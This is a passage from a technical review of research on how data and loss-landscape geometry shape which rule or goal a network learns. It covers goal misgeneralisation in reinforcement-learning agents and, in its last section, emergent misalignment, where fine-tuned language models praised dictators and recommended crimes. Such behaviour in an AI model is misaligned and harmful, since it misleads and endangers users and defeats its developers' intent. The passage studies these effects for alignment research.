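where Eₘ is that task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125. A task with an error of 0.5 gets about 55 times the weight of one with an error of 1.5. The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates t afresh from the examples and so also works for tasks outside the training set. Memorising achieves a lower loss on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

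With few tasks, the transformers went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they specialised. With 362 or more tasks, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain the temporary solution with the free energy formula. Ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower λ than memorising, so the posterior concentrates on ridge regression when there are few examples and on memorising when there are many. They extend this by analogy from the number of examples to the number of training steps. As the explanation requires, the estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the temporary phase began to appear.

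The analogy is incomplete, because the formula implies that the network should eventually memorise for any finite M, but above the threshold it never did. The same trade-off doesn't explain grokking, in which complexity falls. If two solutions fit equally well, the formula's leading terms favour the simpler one from the start, so they don't explain why the network memorises first.

### Stages in small language models

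A network can change algorithm several times while training on ordinary text. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked an estimate of λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off.

During the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens (words or parts of words) tend to follow which others. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages. The researchers found no clear change in behaviour or structure during the final stage, and they cannot fully explain why λ fell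 during part of the induction stage.

A small transformer was also trained on the regression task, with a new t for every sequence. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. A developer who monitored only the ordinary loss would have missed this decline in out-of-distribution performance.

### Data, method and training time

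The share of seeds that follow a rule can change after ordinary accuracy has stopped improving. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, also studied the English question task, with training data that fitted both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule. At the best network depth, average accuracy on sentences that separate the rules was below 40 per cent when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off. Much longer training raised it to a little under 90 per cent. Intermediate depths were the only ones at which most seeds learned the main-clause rule. Earlier researchers had stopped training too soon, which partly explains why they concluded that transformers fail this test.

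More training can make a network generalise worse. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes a network that grokked without weight decay and then lost its ability to generalise after about 10 million steps on the same data. The learning rate can also affect whether a network finds a general solution. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks trained on 20 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 127 found the general solution with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but not with 0.005.

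A prediction such as "70 per cent of seeds will learn Nested" must therefore specify the amount and variety of the data, the training method and the number of steps. If a developer deploys a network after 50,000 steps, the relevant figure is the share of runs that follow Nested at that step, even if every run would eventually learn the same rule.

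## Changing the training data to change the algorithm learned

If low λ makes a rule common, then training data that raise one rule's λ should make that rule rarer across seeds. Wang and Murfet tested this on the bracket task, where networks learn Equal-Count, Nested or something in between from strings that fit both rules. They altered the data and trained new networks, a method they call patterning.

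### Susceptibilities

Patterning requires estimating how each training example affects λ. The estimate is called a susceptibility, a physics term for how strongly a system responds to a small outside influence. *Structural Inference* (2025) developed the idea for small language models.

Let φ(w) be any measurable property of the weights, and take its average over the posterior near a trained solution. Now shift a small share h of the training data onto a single example x, so that the loss becomes

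(1 − h)L(w) + hℓₓ(w),

where ℓₓ is the loss on x. The susceptibility χₓ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h rises from zero, divided by the constant nβ from the sampling formula for λ. It equals

χₓ = −Cov[φ, ℓₓ − L].

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Counting x more heavily makes weights with unusually high loss on x less probable, so if φ is also high at those weights, its average falls. Researchers can therefore predict the response without retraining by sampling weights near the solution, as they do when estimating λ, and recording φ and the loss on each example.

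To study λ, Wang and Murfet let φ be the rise in loss above its value at the solution, because the estimate of λ is nβ times the average of that rise. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) describes other choices of φ. For instance, if φ is the loss on one example, the susceptibility measures how much a different training example influences the network's prediction on it.

Patterning runs the calculation backwards, from a desired change in φ to a change in the data. Each string has one susceptibility at the Nested solution, χᴺ, and another at the Equal-Count solution, χᴱ. To promote Nested, Wang and Murfet want to lower Nested's λ and raise Equal-Count's. Many reweightings of the data would do this, and they look for the smallest. If the two lists of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, the change in each string's weight is proportional to the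 gap

χᴱ − χᴺ.

A string with χᴱ = 3 and χᴺ = 1 gets more weight, and a string with the values reversed gets less.

### Strings that are hard for one rule

Wang and Murfet used the gap to find useful types of string rather than to calculate exact weights:

1. Measure the susceptibilities of 1,024 random training strings in 30 of the original networks.
2. Average them over the three networks with the highest OOD scores (about 91 per cent) and the three with the lowest (0, 0.1 and 11 per cent).
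3. Find the strings with the largest gaps and work out what they have in common.
4. Generate thousands more strings of that type and substitute them for randomly chosen strings that both rules reject.
5. Train 100 new networks on each altered dataset, pairing ten seeds with ten data orders.

The strings predicted to raise Nested's λ were "almost nested", meaning properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Those predicted to raise Equal-Count's λ included "almost equal" strings, such as ")))(", in which the counts differ by two and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones. Both rules reject all these strings, so the new data still don't show which rule is intended.

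The original dataset had 100,000 accepted and 100,000 rejected strings. The almost-nested set has two copies each of 18,300 new strings in place of 36,600 of the rejected ones. The almost-equal set has four copies each of 19,000 new strings in place of 67,100 of the rejected ones. In the table, an OOD accuracy of 1 means the model followed Nested on every test string.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean OOD accuracy of 100 networks |
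|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Raise Nested's | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Raise Equal-Count's | Fell for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

The almost-nested set worked as designed, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost-equal set shifted the results towards Nested, as intended, but it lowered λ in all 15 networks used for the measurement, when it should have raised λ in those that followed Equal-Count. The posterior depends on the difference in λ between the two algorithms, and this difference still moved in Nested's favour. So the changes in λ matched the retraining results for both sets, but the susceptibilities correctly predicted those changes only for the almost-nested set. Many deeper networks score somewhere between the two algorithms, so the mean of 0.497 does not imply that half the networks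 learned Nested.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. Almost-nested strings make up about 0.5 per cent of randomly generated strings but more than a third of the rejected strings in the altered set. Almost-equal strings rose from about 4 per cent to about 70 per cent.

Another possible cause is that the covariance formula keeps φ fixed as the loss on the original data, whereas λ on a new dataset depends on the new loss. Suppose that the loss is w², that nβ is 100, and that examples with loss 3w² replace a tenth of the data. The new loss is 1.2w², which keeps w closer to zero, so the average of w² falls from 0.005 to about 0.0042. The susceptibility is therefore negative, yet λ is 1/2 for both datasets.

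### Does λ explain the shift?

Predicting how the mix of rules changes is easier than predicting the mix itself. Most networks trained on the original data leaned towards Equal-Count, so the theory implies that Equal-Count should have the lower λ on that data. Wang and Murfet analyse the shifts between datasets but do not use the original coefficients to predict the original mix.

Such a prediction would need very precise estimates of λ. With 200,000 training strings, log n is about 12, so the leading terms of the free energy formula give odds of 2 to 1 for a difference of 0.06 in λ, and more than 100 to 1 for a difference of 0.4. In networks with about 150,000 weights, an error of a few tenths could change the prediction from mixed results to nearly all networks learning the same algorithm.

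The retraining results also have a plausible explanation that does not involve λ. A network can reject a string because the counts differ or because closing brackets get ahead of opening ones. In almost-nested strings, closing brackets get ahead only at the very end, so counting is more reliable. In almost-equal strings, the counts differ by the smallest amount possible for an even-length string, but closing brackets are ahead for much of the string. Training on these strings should therefore favour networks that check the order of the brackets, as Nested requires. Both shifts could have been predicted this way without measuring anything.

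Two other factors may have contributed. By the numbers above, the almost-equal set contained about 109,000 rejected strings and 100,000 accepted ones, which might have made networks more likely to reject OOD strings. Learning speed may also matter, since new data could change how fast each rule develops. Li and colleagues found that networks generally take longer to settle on Nested than on Equal-Count, often doing so long after they have learned to classify familiar strings correctly.

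These explanations may be compatible with the geometric one, since strings that make one method less reliable could also raise its λ. The geometric approach has a practical advantage because it found the strings without anyone guessing which cues mattered. Separating the explanations would require strings for which λ and the cues favour different rules, or a comparison with strings chosen in another way, and the experiment included neither.

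### Patterning in language models

Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities to control the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, in a language model with 3 million parameters. They identified the tokens most closely linked to the circuit and changed how much those tokens counted in the loss. Removing them from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form earlier. This is weak evidence for the geometric theory, because almost any account of learning predicts that a network won't learn a pattern that no longer affects its loss. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

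*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and they often score longer answers higher regardless of quality. The researchers tested theirs on pairs of good and bad answers. In the hard pairs, the bad answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, and in the easy pairs, the good answer was. They reweighted 74,508 training pairs to lower the loss on hard pairs and raise it on easy ones. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on hard pairs and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on easy pairs. The model therefore relied less on style, but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

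Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so the susceptibilities reflected more than length. However, φ in this experiment was the loss on the test pairs rather than a measure of λ, so the result does not show that λ determines what a network learns. The pair weights calculated for this model also reduced the bias in models from the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair weights reflect something about the data, not only about the model used to compute them.

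### Complexity and diversity

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed which rule networks learned and made no geometric measurements. They kept the ambiguous questions from the English question task and varied the other training examples, which were statements for the network to copy. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

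None of the 50 seeds learned the main-clause rule when the data contained no centre-embedded statements, but the networks strongly favoured it when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Every network answered familiar questions perfectly in both cases. The researchers' explanation is that a network can usually predict the verb in other sentences from nearby words, but in a centre-embedded sentence it has to keep track of which noun goes with which verb.

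Networks trained on mixed data often did not settle on either rule. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes. In some runs, OOD accuracy swung back and forth throughout training, although the training loss and the accuracy on familiar questions were steady. The stable runs all ended at either 0 or 100 per cent OOD accuracy, and some mixtures produced stable runs of both kinds.

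The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, training was stable, but the networks applied the main-clause rule only to structures they had seen. With five to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the general rule. The same three regimes appeared when most statements favoured the first-auxiliary rule, but the most varied data then led networks to learn that rule.

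The instability could still fit the Bayesian picture, since a noisy sampler would also move back and forth between two regions of similar free energy if the barrier between them were low. But Qin and colleagues did not measure free energy or barriers.

### The training objective

The choice of which words count towards the loss can also change the rule a network learns. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks. Only language modelling, which trains the network to predict every word of both the statement and the question, consistently led to the rule based on sentence structure. On the English question task, its OOD accuracy averaged about 75 per cent over five seeds. The best of the other objectives reached 60 per cent after a search over network sizes. It differed from language modelling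 only in leaving the words of the statement out of the loss.

A network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a network that scored 30 per cent on OOD questions partway through training and switched off selected attention heads. Switching off one set of heads left a subnetwork that scored 100 per cent on those questions, and switching off another left one that scored 0. Both subnetworks still handled familiar questions, and they coexisted for most of training. When the researchers supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fitted only the main-clause rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork for the first-auxiliary rule. The data may therefore determine whether a competing circuit forms at all, as well as which circuit controls the output.

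To explain the preference for structure, Ahuja and colleagues turned to a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject. They wrote one grammar that builds sentences from phrases, another in which each verb agrees with the nearest noun, and a third with no structure, in which any type of word can follow any other. They scored each grammar by adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. Scores closer to zero are better.

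| Sentence types in the data | Phrase grammar | Nearest-noun grammar | No structure | What networks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −1,006 | −1,235 | −2,355 | Agreement with the subject |
| 12 | −203 | −220 | −172 | Neither rule |

With 120 sentence types, the nearest-noun grammar fits the data slightly better than the phrase grammar but is much more complex. With 12 types, the grammar without structure scores best, and the networks showed no preference between the two rules. The phrase grammar still scores better than the nearest-noun grammar on the 12 types, so comparing only those two would have wrongly predicted a preference. The grammar scores match the networks' behaviour on both datasets, but they measure the simplicity of grammars, not of regions in weight space, so they do not show that the rule the networks learned also had the lower λ.

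## Goals learned by reinforcement learning agents

The networks in the bracket task make one decision per string, so researchers can state exactly which rule a network follows. An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes a long series of decisions, and in new surroundings it can behave in ways that look purposeful but are not what its designer wanted. As with the warehouse robot, if pursuing either of two goals brings the same reward in training, the reward alone does not determine which goal the agent learns.

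### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. With so many levels, an agent could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with other seeds did the same.

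The researchers then trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. With just 2 per cent of such levels, the agents misgeneralised far less often, and larger shares helped more. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes by accident, so the researchers also measured how often this happens when the coin is invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on their behaviour.

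"Move right" is only one description of what these agents learned, because the coin, the end wall and rightward movement all went together in training. The agent's network has an actor output, which chooses moves, and a critic output, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials. One training run therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, rightward movement in the actor and the end wall in the critic, which makes it harder to say that a run has learned a single goal.

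An agent can keep pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal even when the stand-in does not match the reward perfectly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed in a region around the top right corner. The agents relied on location unless the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

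The researchers suggest that agents learn such stand-ins because these are easier to learn than the intended goal, either depending on simpler features or giving more frequent feedback. Another of their maze experiments seemed to support the explanation based on simple features.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In that experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Scimeca and colleagues had found that image networks tend to rely on colour rather than shape and can learn colour with far fewer weights, so the obvious explanation was that colour is simpler than shape.

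Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this explanation by training over 1,000 agents. They first found that the original game often erased objects when it shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of large mazes, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The remaining objects were only one to four pixels in size, so they had little visible shape. The researchers therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. These changes also cut the training time from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

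The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object and a random agent took 96, so the researchers could tell from episode length whether an agent had kept its skills. Agents heading for one object stepped on an invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference.

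Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, because neither line is yellow and both have the same shape.

The main reason is how the agent receives colour. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, the channel an agent uses determines which objects it can detect in each test.

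| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible | Only the red line visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible | Only the green line visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel will choose a yellow gem over a red line because it can't detect the red line. An observer would conclude that the agent cares about colour. But when the same agent chooses between a green line and the gem, both are equally bright in its channel, and it may choose the line for its shape. Agents that use different channels earn the same training reward, and the random seed affects which channel an agent uses.

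The original mazes had textured backgrounds with uneven amounts of red, green and blue, which probably explains why the red and green lines gave different results. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colors were much more similar. In a choice between a red and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

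If channels explain the original result, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a linear regression across the 100 agents, the preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the preference for the gem (R² = 0.56). The rest must come from something else. One agent, for instance, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

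Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralisation because a red line appears in only one colour channel. But when the agents could choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the agents must have differed in how they responded to shape or to the yellow line's unfamiliar green signal. The researchers could not explain the split.

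They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three colour channels and so allows more ways of solving the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for outliers. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines. Some of these outliers may look rare only because a search across 11 tests is likely to find something unusual. But if a behaviour occurs in one run in 512, a developer would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once.

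### Goals left over from earlier training

The preference for colour does not hold across environments either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes in small mazes. Some agents had one target throughout, while others switched to a new target halfway through. The researchers then tested all of them on 276 pairs of objects and found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

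The agents' choices were mostly consistent. The researchers scored each object based on an agent's choices in other pairs, and in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After an agent trained on a new target, the features of its original target kept some of their value. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the agent learned less about the new target's other feature.

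Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the target's features until the target reaches a fixed total. Suppose this total is 4, and all features start at zero and change equally fast. Training on a red cross makes red and cross worth 2 each. A red ring is then worth 2, so training on it adds 1 to red and 1 to ring. The agent ends up valuing red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1. In the model, it would choose a blue cross over a blue ring with odds of about 2.7 to 1, and reversing the order of training would reverse this preference. The earlier model with two features that always agree works similarly.

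The full model lets features change at different speeds and influence one another. It uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and when fitted only to agents with one target, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order had only a modest effect overall. The main limitation is that the researchers used one seed per agent, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could reverse a preference. Still, the model predicts much of what agents pursue without using the volume or degeneracy of any solution.

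### Rare levels that separate the goals

The CoinRun result suggests that a few levels with a misplaced coin can be enough to teach the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how rare such levels can be. Suppose that a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, that returns range from 0 to 1, and that the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return could therefore produce this mouse, which might fail in almost every maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The paper proves a general version of this argument, which shows that misgeneralisation is possible. Whether it happens depends on the inductive bias of the training method.

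The proposed remedy is to train the agent to minimise its worst regret instead of maximising its average return. For a policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) and a level θ, regret is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return. An adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of at most 0.01 on ordinary training levels, but it could have a regret of 1 on the levels that the adversary chooses.

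A second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε on average under any mixture of levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy this close to ideal has regret of at most ε on every level. An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret might choose mazes that no agent can solve.

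The adversary keeps a collection of training levels on which it estimates high regret, and more advanced versions also create variations of these levels. In the corner maze, ordinary training misgeneralised unless about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, but all the regret-based methods worked when only 1 per cent did. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training also worked at 1 per cent. The strongest method combined editing levels with calculating the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three test environments at every nonzero share of unusual levels that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

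For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it from the highest return the agent has achieved so far. This estimate failed in the game with keys and chests, where the agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests. The adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret on those levels, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires correct rewards on the rare levels and some way to reach them. When the training mixture contained no rare levels, the adversary could help only if its edits could create them.

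When two goals earn equal reward, regret-based training makes the rewards unequal by finding levels on which the goals conflict. It does not predict which goal an agent would learn if the rewards stayed equal.

### Regret in place of loss

If the goals conflict only in rare levels, the wrong goal costs little reward on average, and a simpler agent may outweigh a more successful one for some time. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* makes this trade-off precise by extending the free energy formula from loss to regret. Let R(w) be the expected return of an agent with weights w, and let R_max be the best achievable return. The regret

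G(w) = R_max − R(w)

now plays the role of the loss.

In supervised learning, the posterior depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct outputs. Rewards are not probabilities, so the paper uses a principle from control theory that makes the probability of an outcome proportional to exp(−cost). After n episodes, the posterior density of a weight setting is then proportional to

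φ(w) · exp(−nGₙ(w)),

where φ is the prior and Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret from those episodes.

Estimating the regret is complicated because the agent generates its own data, and its weights change as it learns. Let vᵢ be the weights that produced episode τᵢ. Averaging the regret of past episodes would describe these older agents, not an agent with weights w. The paper corrects for this with the formula

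Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q(τᵢ; w) / q(τᵢ; vᵢ)] · g(τᵢ),

where q(τ; w) is the probability that an agent with weights w would produce episode τ, and g(τ) is how far its return falls short of the best expected return from the same starting position. The environment affects both probabilities equally, so only the agents' choices matter. For example, if the old agent chose each of an episode's two moves with probability 0.5 and the new agent would choose each with probability 0.8, the episode counts 0.64/0.25, or 2.56 times.

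With these replacements, the free energy formula keeps its earlier form, except that λ now measures the degeneracy of the regret. The posterior therefore favours a simple agent over a complex one with less regret until n / log n reaches Δλ / ΔG, where Δλ and ΔG are the differences in λ and regret.

Suppose Δλ is 200, and the simple agent earns nothing in levels where the goals conflict, while the complex agent always earns 1. If the goals conflict in 10 per cent of levels, ΔG is 0.1 and the posterior switches to the complex agent at about 19,800 episodes. If they conflict in 1 per cent, it switches at about 248,000. In practice, changing the levels would also change λ, but the example shows why the posterior might favour the wrong goal for longer when conflicts are rare.

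### A mouse that learns in phases

The researchers tested the theory in a simpler version of the corner maze, a grid of 11 by 11 cells with no inner walls. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random cell in the other 60 per cent. A mouse that reached the cheese after T steps earned a reward of γ^(T−1), with a discount rate γ of 0.98, so reaching it in ten steps earned about 0.83. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

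During training, the agents' behaviour stayed much the same for long periods and then changed quickly. The researchers estimated λ in each phase for 25 seeds.

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean λ estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner-seeking | Heads for the top left corner and takes any cheese on the way | 126 | 47 |
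| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose. An agent taken from one of these runs after 2,000 updates would have skilfully sought the corner instead of the cheese, although the same run later learned the intended goal.

During the cheese-seeking phase, λ gradually fell while the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that the network came to produce the same behaviour in a simpler way. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the susceptibilities used in patterning so that they apply to regret. They argue that these susceptibilities also reveal internal changes that researchers could not detect from the policy alone.

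Not every run went through all three phases. The researchers tried 12 combinations of discount rate and cheese placement, with 14 or 15 seeds each. With a discount rate of 0.99 and cheese placed at random in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes, agents went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese. With a rate of 0.98 and cheese placed at random in 70 per cent of episodes, only some runs skipped the corner-seeking phase.

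The free energy formula allows for such skips, but the measured values of λ imply that the posterior should also skip the corner-seeking phase in the main setting. For idealised versions of the three policies, the regrets are about 0.51 for drifting, 0.37 for corner-seeking and 0 for cheese-seeking. Moving from drifting to corner-seeking therefore adds about 700 to λ for each unit of regret removed, compared with about 590 for moving directly to cheese-seeking, so the posterior would switch to cheese-seeking before corner-seeking became preferable to drifting. The corner-seeking λ would have to be below about 110, not 126, for this phase ever to have the lowest free energy. A modest error in the estimates could explain the difference, but the paper's comparison across 23 runs also found that λ rose faster relative to the fall in regret at the start of the corner-seeking phase than at its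 end.

The dynamics of gradient descent may explain the phase better than the Bayesian account does. A policy of heading for the corner does better than drifting, and gradient descent may easily reach it from drifting in small steps, even if the posterior never favours it. Saddle-to-saddle theory also predicts long plateaus and increasingly complex solutions, so falling regret with rising λ does not by itself favour the Bayesian account.

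The timing does not match in any simple way either. With the measured values of λ, the posterior would shift away from drifting after about 5,000 episodes. But the researchers ran 9,600 copies of the environment in parallel for each update, and the corner-seeking phase began at about 990 updates, according to a formula they fitted to the results. Rewards also have no natural unit. Dividing them all by 1,000 would leave the best policy and λ unchanged but make the predicted switch happen more than 1,000 times later. The theory therefore cannot predict when an agent will change its behaviour without a way to convert episodes in the formula into updates in training. The paper describes the link between the posterior and SGD as an open problem and treats its predictions as qualitative.

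The proof also requires that no episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when results depend on chance. If the best option is a bet that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the best expected return is 0.5, and every winning episode exceeds it. For suboptimal policies, such as drifting and corner-seeking, researchers would also have to check a condition on how much the regret estimates vary. Finally, the proof assumes smooth networks, but the mouse agents used ReLU units, which are not smooth.

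The experiment also leaves open whether λ can predict which goal an agent learns when both goals earn the same reward. If the cheese is always in the corner, corner-seeking and cheese-seeking both have zero regret, so the formula's leading terms depend only on their λ values on those levels. The researchers' estimates of these values, made using agents trained on mixed levels, varied much more within and between seeds than those in the table. Estimating λ at a single point in training took about five hours on a graphics processor, while training the agent took about three. For an agent this small, it would take less computing time to train several copies and see where they go.

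## Broad and narrow changes in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished language model on a small new dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers called this spread of harmful behavior from one narrow field to many others "emergent misalignment". The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

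As with the CoinRun agents, the training data do not determine which solution the model learns. A dataset of bad medical advice is consistent with a model that gives bad advice only about medicine and with one that gives bad advice about everything. If loss-landscape geometry favours one of these solutions, measurements of the fine-tuned weights might reveal it.

The size of the effect depends on how researchers test for it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that in the original study, 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates also depend on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the thresholds. They also point out that models with similar overall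 rates can misbehave in very different ways.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, so they could compare this narrow solution with the broad one. Their dataset had 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Adding good advice from other fields did not confine the bad advice to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one well.

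They succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine. GPT-4o turned each medical question, with its right and wrong answers, into a parallel example from another field, such as finance. Training then minimised

cross-entropy on bad medical advice + c · KL divergence on other advice,

where the KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

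| Training data and method | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | About 60% | About 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to 12 parts good advice | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

With a weak penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. These models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers before scaling. With a stronger penalty, scaling up no longer had this effect, and the researchers used those models for the comparison.

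### Efficiency and stability

The experiments compared broad and narrow solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning, all applied at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One added a single learned vector to the layer's activations. The other two used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them, one with rank 1 and the other with rank 32.

They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small weight norm. To measure this, they multiplied each fine-tuned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than the broad solutions'.

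To measure stability, they replaced the fine-tuned weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. As ε increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solutions in all three set-ups. If y is as long as x, the noise grows and shrinks with the weights, which avoids the rescaling objection to flatness measures. But the two measures then overlap. A solution with twice the norm moves twice as far for the same ε, and in a valley of equal curvature its loss rises four times as much. Some of the narrow solutions' fragility may therefore come from their larger norm.

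The third test was to remove the penalty from a narrow model and continue training on the medical data. Both the vector and the LoRA models became broadly misaligned. No barrier was high enough to keep them at the narrow solution, so that solution was probably not a separate basin of the medical loss.

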